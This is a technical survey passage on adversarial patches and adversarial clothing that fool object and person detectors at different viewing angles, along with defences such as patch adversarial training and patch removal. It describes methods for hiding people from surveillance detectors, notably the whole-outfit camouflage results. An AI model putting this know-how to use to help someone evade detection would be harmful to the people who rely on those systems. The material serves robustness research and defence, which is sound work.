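When someone wearing a patch turns to the side, the patch looks narrower but stays just as tall. Rotating or evenly resizing a photograph can't reproduce that change, so training on in-plane rotations doesn't prepare a detector for tilted surfaces. A flat patch seen almost edge-on has little effect on the detector, so defenders should worry about intermediate angles, where the patch still works but rotated training images no longer resemble the camera's view of it.

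### How tilt changes a patch

From a distance, a yaw of t multiplies the width of a flat patch by cos t and leaves its height alone. We can write this as a matrix A and compare it with an in-plane rotation by φ combined with even scaling by s:

$$A_t=\begin{pmatrix}\cos t&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad sR_\varphi=\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=s\cos\varphi,\ b=s\sin\varphi$$

The Frobenius distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Here its square is

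$$\|A_t-sR_\varphi\|_F^2=(\cos t-a)^2+(1-a)^2+2b^2$$

This is smallest when b = 0 and a = (1 + cos t)/2, which leaves an error of (1 − cos t)/√2. Since b = 0 means no rotation, turning the image by any angle makes the match worse. The table applies the result to a patch 100 pixels square.

| Yaw | Apparent width | Side of the closest square | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 94 pixels | 97 pixels | 0.04 |
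| 40° | 77 pixels | 88 pixels | 0.17 |
| 60° | 50 pixels | 75 pixels | 0.35 |
| 70° | 34 pixels | 67 pixels | 0.47 |

The patch loses only 6 pixels of width over the first 20° of yaw, but 16 between 60° and 70°. However, the error only measures a mismatch of shapes, and a detector might still work well on a squashed shape that was absent from its training data.

Unlike roll, tilt also destroys detail. Stripes that are 2 pixels wide when viewed head-on shrink to 1 pixel at 60° of yaw and start to blur into each other beyond that. Training can't teach a detector to recover stripes that the camera didn't record, and the attacker can't rely on them either.

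At close range, perspective adds a further change. If the patch is centred in the view at distance d, a point at horizontal offset u on its surface appears at

$$x=\frac{f\,u\cos t}{d+u\sin t}$$

where f is the camera's focal length. The nearer edge looks taller than the farther one, so a square becomes a trapezium. For a patch 30 cm wide at two metres, the size that Tan and colleagues printed on their T-shirts, a yaw of 60° makes the near edge about 14% taller than the far edge. At eight metres the difference is about 3%.

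A chest is curved, so the apparent width of a patch on it doesn't follow the cosine rule exactly. If the torso is a cylinder and the patch wraps around a quarter of it, then at 60° of yaw, 17% of the patch is out of sight and the rest takes up 52% of the original apparent width. At 90°, a flat patch would have vanished, but half of this one is still visible, squeezed into 21% of the original width. The camera captures only a distorted piece of the pattern the attacker optimised, which *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls the segment-missing problem.

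### A simulated patch at every angle

The most systematic measurements of yaw and roll come from Lennon and colleagues. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with patches, each designed to make it output one particular class, such as "mailbox". They chose 15 target classes, in three groups of five, based on how well patches for them had worked in early trials. During optimisation, they rotated each patch by random angles within a set range, applying the full perspective transformation. They then inserted the finished patch into 320 new photographs at each test angle.

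To summarise the results, they defined mean Attack Success over Transformations (mAST):

$$\text{mAST}_\phi=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_\alpha^\beta S_c(\phi)\,d\phi$$

S_c(φ) is the success rate of the patch for target c at angle φ, and α and β are the ends of the tested range. The score is therefore the success rate averaged over angles and targets, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

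| Angles used to optimise the patch | Five strongest targets | Middle five | Five weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw, none | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw, up to 20° | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Yaw, up to 40° | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Yaw, up to 60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Roll, none | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll, up to 45° | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Roll, up to 90° | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Roll, up to 180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

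For the strongest targets, optimising the patch for every roll angle raised its score from 0.08 to 0.81. Optimising it for yaw raised the score only from 0.34 to 0.52. Success fell steeply once the yaw reached about 60°, and by 70° it was zero in almost every case, even for patches optimised at up to 60°. Lennon and colleagues attribute this cutoff to foreshortening and say that optimising a patch beyond about 30° of yaw has only marginal benefit.

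An unprepared patch, however, tolerated yaw better than roll, as Schack and colleagues' printed global patch did. The yaw tests covered 180°, so a score of 0.34 is equivalent to complete success within about 30° of head-on. The roll tests covered the full circle, so a score of 0.08 is equivalent to complete success within about 14° of upright. Yaw is the harder case for an attacker who prepares, because the cutoff limits what preparation can achieve. If nothing works beyond 70°, the yaw score can't exceed 0.78 however well the attacker optimises.

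Foreshortening may not fully explain the cutoff. A patch at 60° of yaw covers about half as many pixels as it does head-on, and in a separate distance test, Lennon and colleagues found that patches worked better when they looked larger. They didn't compare a tilted patch with a smaller one facing the camera, so we can't tell how much of the drop in effectiveness comes from the lost area and how much from the changed shape.

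They tested yaw but not pitch, arguing that the choice of axis makes no difference to the optimisation. That is reasonable for a square pasted at random into a photograph, but less safe for a patch attached to an object, since the axis of tilt made a large difference for the tennis racket in Schack and colleagues' tests. When yaw and roll varied together, the patches responded to each much as they had when only one varied.

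This experiment cannot show how a rotation-trained model would respond, because Lennon and colleagues trained only the patches on rotations and left the classifier unchanged. They also tested no printed patches or detectors, and their simulation left out changes in lighting and colour. A patch that hides an object may keep working at steeper angles than theirs did, because it doesn't have to make the model choose one particular class out of a thousand.

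### The angles that rotation training leaves open

If training on in-plane rotations did protect a detector from patches that face the camera, small tilts would probably not undo that protection. At 20° the patch is only 6% narrower, and people's clothing varies far more than that in ordinary photographs. At very steep tilts the detector would hardly need protection from a single flat patch. It would be vulnerable from somewhere above 20° or 30° up to the angle at which the patch fails even without any defence.

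That upper end varies with the patch, the model and the distance. In simulation it was 60° to 70° of yaw. In print it ranged from about 40° for Schack and colleagues' global patch to at least 60° for their local patch in the best case. For a single flat patch, 30° to 60° is a sensible range to test first, but it is only a rough guide, partly because the lower limit comes from geometry and not from any measurement of a rotation-trained detector.

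Angles in this range are common in practice and can occur without the wearer turning. A camera mounted 4 metres above the ground sees a patch on someone's chest, 1.3 metres up, at a pitch of about 15° when the person is 10 metres away and 42° when they are 3 metres away.

Ordinary photographs show many people from the side, so a detector trained on them learns to find people who have turned, but usually not people who have turned while wearing an adversarial pattern. In-plane rotation doesn't supply the missing examples, because it only adds rolled versions of the same photographs.

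### Flat patches made for wide angles

An attacker can try to widen the range of angles at which a flat patch works. Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AngleRoCL* for appearing attacks, which use printed images that a detector mistakes for a stop sign. They started from two existing methods, NDDA and MAGIC, that generate such images by prompting a text-to-image model for oddities such as "a blue square stop sign". Just prompting the model for a sign that is detectable from many angles made the results worse.

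Instead, they added a new word to the image model's vocabulary. They generated patches from prompts containing the word, warped the patches to nine horizontal angles between −75° and 75°, and adjusted only the word's internal representation until YOLOv5 detected a stop sign with higher confidence. Anyone can then use the word in a new prompt to generate a patch without optimising it separately.

The table gives the average success rate over all test angles and five detectors. The digital tests ran from −90° to 90° in six road scenes, and the printed ones from −70° to 70° beside a real road.

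| Method | Digital | Digital with new word | Printed | Printed with new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDDA | 23.79% | 36.02% | 28.37% | 51.75% |
| MAGIC | 26.26% | 32.51% | 22.72% | 65.86% |

Ji and colleagues report relative gains for NDDA of 58.96% in digital tests and 82.41% in print, or about 12 and 23 percentage points. The digital figure matches the average of the percentage gains in the six scenes, which gives extra weight to scenes where the original patches did badly. Comparing the overall averages, as the paper's results section does, gives 51.4%.

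The improvement with printed patches is large, and it recurred at three sites in additional tests with fewer patches, where the NDDA average rose by 15 to 20 points. This is consistent with the cutoff that Lennon and colleagues found, because an average over 15 angles can double even if the patches have little success at the steepest ones. The printed tests also stopped at 70°, about where the simulated patches failed completely.

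A stop-sign patch may also have an advantage over a hiding patch, because detectors learn to recognise real stop signs at an angle and a patch that keeps some of a real sign's features can benefit from that training. Colour seems to be one such feature. When the prompts changed the sign's colour, YOLOv5's average detection rate fell from 56.64% to 21.17%, and the new word brought it back to 62.33%. In the model's internal representation, the word was closer to "red" than to the other colours and shapes that Ji and colleagues report. Part of the gain may therefore come from patches that look more like stop signs, which wouldn't help someone trying to hide a person.

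All of this preparation applies to the patch, and Ji and colleagues trained no detectors. They also used only horizontal angles, so they did not test a high camera looking down.

### Patterns that cover the whole body

An attacker can avoid foreshortening more effectively by covering every side of the wearer with the pattern. If we again model the body as a cylinder, 87% of its visible width is tilted by less than 60° from any horizontal viewing direction. As one part of the pattern turns out of view, another comes into view, so a limit on how far a single patch can tilt no longer protects the detector.

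Repeating an ordinary patch all over a shirt doesn't fully solve the problem, because the camera may capture pieces of several copies but no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues therefore optimised a texture so that any piece cut from it would work as an adversarial patch. They treated a small pattern as if its left edge joined its right and its top joined its bottom, and took random crops across the joins during optimisation, so the finished pattern repeats without a visible break. They made dresses, skirts and T-shirts from it and filmed three people turning through a full circle. The clothes significantly lowered the performance of several detectors.

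Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, designed a camouflage pattern on 3D models of a person in a T-shirt and trousers. During optimisation they sampled viewing angles around the person, favouring those where the detector was still confident and the camouflage was therefore weakest.

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared such outfits with smaller patches in simulation. Its design, also called AdvTiles, builds camouflage from small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement on a 3D human model. AdvReal is a localised patch, and AdvCaT is the 2023 camouflage. The table gives attack success rates by horizontal viewing angle.

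| Pattern | 0° | 45° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvReal, localised patch | 80.8% | 51.1% | 46.6% | 90.7% |
| AdvCaT, whole outfit | 49.0% | 19.6% | 77.0% | 44.9% |
| AdvTiles, whole outfit | 98.3% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| Random camouflage | 24.0% | 14.1% | 49.3% | 37.6% |

At 90°, the detector missed 46.6% of people with the AdvReal patch and 49.3% of people in random camouflage that nobody had optimised. The simulated person was hard to detect from the side, and the patch seems to have added nothing. The random pattern covered more of the body than the patch did, so this isn't an exact control, but it suggests that the patch's own effect declined much more steeply between 0° and 90° than the drop in the miss rate from 80.8% to 46.6% would indicate.

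AdvTiles beat the random pattern by 74 points from the front and by 47 points from the side. Covering the whole outfit isn't enough alone, as AdvCaT was only about five points better than random camouflage at 45°. Every design was less successful when viewed from above, where even a pattern that wraps around the body horizontally is tilted relative to the camera. When the vertical angle increased from 5° to 30°, AdvReal's success rate fell from 85.5% to 49.5%, while AdvTiles' fell from 98.8% to 88.9%.

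Much of the advantage came from coverage. In another digital test, against YOLOv5, Wang and colleagues repeated older localised patterns over the whole outfit. AdvReal rose from 72.5% to 97.2%, close to AdvTiles' 97.5%, and an early patch for hiding people rose from 12.6% to 62.1%. Random camouflage over the same clothing reached only 12.8%, so the repeated patterns did not work by hiding the fabric.

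Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, found a similar effect with printed T-shirts. A small element repeated over the whole shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of video frames, compared with 42% for a single large patch. But the wearer turned only about 20° to each side, so the larger area helped even when the patch was facing the camera, and the test gives no evidence about steep angles. For each shirt, the test used roughly 200 frames from a six-second video of one person. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the effective sample is much smaller. The pattern also failed completely against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so wide coverage doesn't make an attack work on other detectors.

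Wang and colleagues then made their design into real clothes, which had a success rate above 90% at most angles across the full 360°. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In the simulation, the detector missed about half of the people in random camouflage when it saw them from the side. The two control patterns weren't the same, but the gap suggests that the simulated person was harder to detect in profile than a real one. This is a reason to trust the result from the real clothes more than the simulated success rates, and to treat whole-outfit patterns as the main exception to the idea that a large yaw makes a patch ineffective.

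### Training on tilted views

If in-plane rotation can't imitate tilt, a developer might use a transformation that can. The options differ in how much of the change they reproduce:

| Change to the training images | Narrows a flat surface | Makes the near edge larger | Shows the object's other sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane rotation and even scaling | no | no | no |
| Different scaling of width and height | yes | no | no |
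| Perspective warp | yes | yes | no |
| Pictures of 3D objects from new viewpoints | yes | yes | yes |

A perspective warp tilts the whole photograph as if it were a flat poster. This is accurate for a road sign, which is flat, but it turns a person into a squashed front view, without the shoulder or side of the head that a real rotation would reveal. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, make the general point that 2D image transformations cannot simply simulate 3D viewpoint changes.

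They trained classifiers on 3D viewpoints instead. They collected 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes and built a neural model of each one that could render it from any direction. They then searched for the viewpoints at which the classifier made the largest errors and retrained it on those views mixed with ordinary photographs. For each class, they trained on nine objects and tested on the tenth. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and at adversarial viewpoints for ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

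| Views added in training | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Adversarial views | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Training on random viewpoints helped a good deal, and searching for the worst ones helped much more. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern with in-plane rotations and shifts, but here accuracy on ordinary photographs barely fell.

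The benefit was much smaller on real images. On frames from real videos of five kinds of object, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 improved by 0.5 to 5.5 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions, its accuracy rose from 35.92% to 37.39%, while training on random viewpoints instead barely changed accuracy. The large gains may therefore depend partly on testing with the same kind of computer-generated images used in training.

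Ruan and colleagues used no patches and no detectors. Their definition of viewpoint invariance nevertheless has a consequence for patches that in-plane invariance lacks. A model f is viewpoint-invariant if it gives the same answer for an object from every viewpoint. Let P(v) be the view from direction v of a person with a patch on the chest, and let N(v) be the same view without the patch. From behind, the patch is out of sight and the two views are identical, so

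$$f(P_{\text{front}})=f(P_{\text{back}})=f(N_{\text{back}})=f(N_{\text{front}})$$

A patch worn on the front of the body can't be seen from behind, so a perfectly viewpoint-invariant model would give the same answer from the front with or without the patch. If it recognised the person without the patch, it would also recognise them with it. This argument doesn't apply to camera roll, because the patch stays in view at every roll angle.

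Real training falls well short of this ideal because it encourages equal answers only for the objects in the training set, none of which carried a patch. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) uses the same form of training and adds a certified method, meaning one with a mathematical guarantee. But a guarantee about viewpoints of a clean object would not extend to the same object with a patch on it.

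The argument also fails for clothing with a pattern on every side, since the pattern is visible from every view. Viewpoint training could then help only by making the model's features harder to disrupt. A limited search found no study that trained a detector on perspective warps or 3D viewpoints and then attacked it with either a one-sided patch or an all-around pattern.

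## Does training on rotated patches work better than training on rotated images?

Training on images that contain adversarial patches has made some detectors much harder to fool with new patches, but it doesn't always work. In Lee and colleagues' tests, new patches fooled a detector trained this way almost as often as one trained on augmented images without patches. None of the results below shows how much the angle of the training patches mattered. In the most thorough study of person detection, the researchers don't describe rotating the patches.

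### How patch adversarial training works

In patch adversarial training, the developer builds an attack into every round of training:

1. The software takes a training image and chooses a position, size and angle for a patch on one of the objects.
2. It pastes the patch there and keeps the object's correct class and box.
3. It changes the patch's pixels to increase the detector's error, often in several small steps.
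4. It adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce the error on the patched image.
5. It moves on to other images, usually including clean ones to protect ordinary accuracy.

In the notation used earlier, the developer looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\ t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\max_\delta\ J\big(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y\big)\right]$$

The random transformation t sets the patch's position, size and angle. The maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst-case patch.

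Training on patched images teaches the detector to keep its boxes unchanged when a patch is added, which is what a defender wants. Training on rotated clean images instead teaches it to turn its boxes with the scene. Rotating only the patch also leaves the object's labelled box unchanged, so the developer avoids the oversized labels that rotating the whole image can produce.

The two kinds of rotation prepare the detector for different situations:

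| Training images | Contain an adversarial pattern | Include camera roll | Include patches pinned on crookedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, rotated | no | yes | no |
| Upright images with upright patches | yes | no | no |
| Upright images with turned patches | yes | no | yes |
| Images with turned patches, then rotated as a whole | yes | yes | yes |

None of these includes tilt, but a developer could apply a perspective warp to the patch alone and paste it onto a photograph of someone turned by about the same angle.

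### Patches combined with faint noise

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with a mixture of patches and faint noise. Each object had a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, with sides 28% as long as the diagonal of the object's bounding box. They placed the patch at random near the centre of the box, because a detector could learn to infer the box from a patch that was always in the same place.

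The software then divided the patch into 64 small squares and kept the 32 where changing the pixels affected the error most. It also added noise of up to 4/255 of the brightness range to the whole image. Within the patch, the limit was 64/255, or about a quarter of the range, so the object remained partly visible. To save time, the software used a single calculation to update both the attack and the detector.

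Li and colleagues varied the patches' positions and scaled the patches with the boxes, but they don't describe rotating them. They also didn't test the angle in their ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time.

They tested each defence with adaptive attacks. They pasted AdvPatch, a square patch for hiding people, into photographs. AdvTexture, the repeating pattern from 2022, and AdvCaT, the camouflage from 2023, covered the clothes of a computer-generated person. The table gives AP for people at an IoU of 0.5, out of 100. Jedi is a method that finds and removes patches.

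| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean generated images | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training with faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lost less than one point on clean photographs and did much better than the other defences against both textures. The fairest comparison is with noise-only training, since both methods started from a network that had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet. PBCAT scored 21 points higher than noise-only training on AdvPatch and 30 points higher on AdvTexture.

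The ablation suggests that patches alone were not enough:

| Training attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected parts of patches and noise | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

The detector trained only on square patches scored slightly lower against AdvPatch than the one with no defence. This may be because the training patches only tinted the object, whereas a real patch completely replaces the pixels it covers. The full method's AdvTexture score is 63.3 here but 60.2 in the main results, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

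The gains also depended on the detector. Against AdvPatch, PBCAT raised the AP of DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 2.4 to 56.3, but it raised the AP of FCOS, a single-stage detector, only from 53.9 to 58.0. Li and colleagues didn't test any YOLO models because they had no adversarially trained starting network for them.

Li and colleagues' physical test used four videos of people in adversarial clothes, supplied by the researchers who had designed the patterns. The ordinary detector often missed the wearers, while the PBCAT detector found them in most frames. The paper gives no detection rates or results by angle. The test was also not adaptive, because the clothes came from earlier attacks and were not designed to fool PBCAT. Scores can be much lower under adaptive attack. In digital tests, PBCAT scored 90.9 against patches that another attack, T-SEA, generated using the ordinary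 detector, but 77.6 against AdvPatch patches made for PBCAT itself.

### Road signs at their real angles

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, tested patches at more realistic angles. They collected 14,651 road signs from street photographs and marked reference points on each one, usually four, to work out how it was turned and tilted. Their software then warped a digital patch to match the sign and adjusted its brightness and contrast to match the lighting. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. A full perspective warp placed the patch's corners more accurately than moving and resizing it.

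They also trained three detectors adversarially, with a new patch for each sign at a random position. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified. The small patch was 10 inches square, and the large attack used two patches of 10 by 20 inches.

| Detector and training | No patch | Small patch | Large patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 4.3 | 15.4 | 50.0 |
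| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 3.1 | 3.8 | 13.9 |
| YOLOF, ordinary | 18.5 | 33.7 | 72.8 |
| YOLOF, adversarial | 21.0 | 22.5 | 57.7 |
| DINO, ordinary | 14.1 | 32.0 | 62.8 |
| DINO, adversarial | 9.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the effect of the small patch, but YOLOF still failed on more than half of the signs with large patches. It is unclear whether the training made detection worse on clean images. Hingun and colleagues conclude that mAP fell by about five points, yet their main results show no loss for any of the three detectors. The five-point figure may refer to a simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 classes of sign, used in an earlier edition of the paper.

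Hingun and colleagues matched patches to each sign's pose in the test images. They couldn't do this in the training images, which came from a different dataset that lacks the outlines the software needs to calculate a sign's pose. By default, the attack rotated patches by up to 15° during optimisation. The training used the same type of attack, so it may have included those rotations, but Hingun and colleagues don't say so or compare this training with training on upright patches.

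On the simpler benchmark, they measured how much a realistic pose matters to an undefended detector. Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack was 53.2 with the full perspective warp and 49.9 when the software only moved and resized the patch. Leaving out the lighting adjustment lowered it to 39.3. Pose may have had a small effect because few road signs are likely to appear steeply tilted to a driver. If so, this benchmark would show little benefit from training on rotated patches even if such training helped elsewhere.

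DINO's results need a further check, because the adversarially trained version missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to some of the patches. It may, for example, have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. An evaluator could test this by putting patches on blank walls and counting the signs the detector reports.

Hingun and colleagues also tried making a separate patch for every sign. On the simpler benchmark, this raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 16.0% against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, and from 0.1% to 2.7% against DINO. They ran these attacks for only 100 steps instead of 1,000 to limit computation, so longer attacks might succeed more often. They describe their conclusion that the detectors are robust as tentative.

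### Old patches and new ones

Training on a fixed set of patches can fail against new ones. Lee and colleagues pasted 50 patches from their fast generator into COCO images and trained YOLOv5 on equal numbers of clean and patched images. Clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell only from 0.658 to 0.655. On the training patches, the attack success rate fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. When Lee and colleagues made new patches for the trained detector, the success rate rose to 58.8%, 3.3 points below the ordinary detector's.

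The 16.2% figure is also suspicious. The trained detector missed 39.2% of objects in clean images, so it apparently found far more objects when patches partly covered them. Lee and colleagues may have tested the detector on its training images, or it may have learned that a patch marks an object. Either would make this figure a poor measure of protection.

PBCAT and REAP kept changing the patches as the detector learned, whereas Lee and colleagues prepared theirs in advance. That may explain much of the difference in results, although the detectors and attacks also differed. Rotating a prepared patch to more angles would add variety, but it wouldn't train the detector on new patterns an attacker could design in response.

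In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) added a "patch" class to YOLOv2 so that the resulting detector, Ad-YOLO, can draw one box around a person and another around the patch. They made 200 patches by attacking four successive versions of YOLOv2, retraining each later version on patches made for the earlier ones. They used 160 patches for training and kept 40 for testing.

Ad-YOLO was probably trained on rotated patches. Its training objective includes a random transformation of each patch, and Ji and colleagues used the AdvPatch attack, whose transformations include rotation and scaling, according to Zheng and colleagues. The description of the training doesn't specify the range of angles.

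On clean photographs of people, Ad-YOLO had an AP of 86.9% and YOLOv2 had 88.1%. Ad-YOLO scored 77.8% on unfamiliar photographs with the 40 held-out patches. When Ji and colleagues made new patches for each detector, Ad-YOLO scored 80.3% and YOLOv2 scored 33.9%.

The new patches apparently did less damage to Ad-YOLO than the held-out ones, which nobody had optimised against it. A thorough search should find a patch at least as harmful as those already available, so the 80.3% figure probably overstates Ad-YOLO's robustness. Li and colleagues later rebuilt the method on Faster R-CNN, and it scored 39.0 under their adaptive AdvPatch attack, less than two points above the undefended detector. The change of detector may have contributed to the low score, but the result is a reason not to rely on the 80.3% figure.

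Its successor, Ad_YOLO+, addresses rotation more directly. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) presents it as a defence for moving robots, whose cameras see patches at changing scales, positions and orientations. Ad_YOLO+ adds a patch-detection layer to YOLOv5x and is trained on images from COCO and VisDrone, a collection of drone footage. The paper reports that it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks in both static and moving scenes in the AirSim simulator. This result supports the design as a whole, but can't show whether the varied orientations helped more than the varied scales, the new layer or the drone images.

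### Finding and removing the patch

An operator can instead leave the detector unchanged and add software that finds the patch and covers it. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such methods on 11 detectors in their benchmark of 11 defences. They included Ad-YOLO by blacking out whatever it labelled as a patch, so its score measures patch removal rather than the original design. The table gives average AP for people, out of 100, for the undefended detectors and four of the methods.

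| Defence | Clean images | Images with hiding patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 |
| Ad-YOLO, used for removal | 92.7 | 63.1 |

The best methods recovered most of the lost accuracy, though PAD took about 30 seconds per image. These scores come from patches made for the undefended detectors. Zheng and colleagues found that several of the methods were much weaker under adaptive attacks and that PAD held up best. However, they couldn't calculate how changes to the patch would affect PAD's output, so they attacked it indirectly by making the patch blend in with its surroundings, and a better attack might defeat it.

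Patch removal also did badly against clothing. In Li and colleagues' tests, no method for removing patches or suppressing their effects scored above 6.0 against either texture. But Li and colleagues didn't test PAD or NutNet, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test a detector trained like PBCAT, so the strongest methods of each type still need a direct comparison.

Rotating a patch can affect its removal because NAPGuard draws upright boxes. The box around a square patch turned by 45° has twice the patch's area, so blacking it out would hide more of the person. Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard did worse on irregular shapes, partly because it draws rectangular boxes and had been trained only on rectangular patches. They don't report a separate test with rotated squares.

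Their physical test did vary the angle. They photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and at angles from −90° to 90°. This produced 540 frames, an average of 18 per type. They don't name the axis of rotation, although the range suggests it was yaw.

The defences did worst between −30° and 30°, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles. The patches probably weakened as they turned away from the camera, so the higher AP at steep angles doesn't show that the defences handled those angles well.

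PAD did worse in this test than its digital results suggested, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and covered them up. An adversarially trained detector doesn't cover anything up, so it avoids that error. But Zheng and colleagues' physical test doesn't show how one would perform at the same angles.

### What rotation could add

Whole-image rotation could still help an adversarially trained detector when the camera rolls, and rotating the training patches could help when someone wears a patch at an angle. Hingun and colleagues used no ordinary data augmentation. They expect adding it would improve both accuracy and robustness, but they didn't test this.

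There are also reasons to expect rotation to reduce robustness. Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should use rotated images and patches together from the start instead of adding rotation afterwards, and that even this may reduce robustness somewhat. Making the training attack harder can also weaken the defence. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of their training patches, AP against AdvPatch fell from 78.3 to 63.4.

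The missing ablation would train four copies of one detector with the same patch adversarial training:

| Version | Training images | Training patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | upright | upright |
| 2 | rotated | upright relative to the object |
| 3 | upright | turned relative to the object |
| 4 | rotated | turned relative to the object |

Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show what rotation augmentation adds to patch adversarial training, and comparing versions 1 and 3 would show what rotating the patches adds. Version 4 would show whether the two work together. The evaluator would need to make new patches for every version and optimise them over the same range of angles. In Hingun and colleagues' tests on artificial road signs, changing that range altered the attack success rate by up to 20–40 points for many signs.

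The tests should cover camera roll, crooked patches and yaw separately, with a random patch and no patch as controls at each angle. The training would be feasible for a research group. Li and colleagues trained their Faster R-CNN in 44 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, so four similar runs would take just over a week, plus the time to optimise and print the patches.
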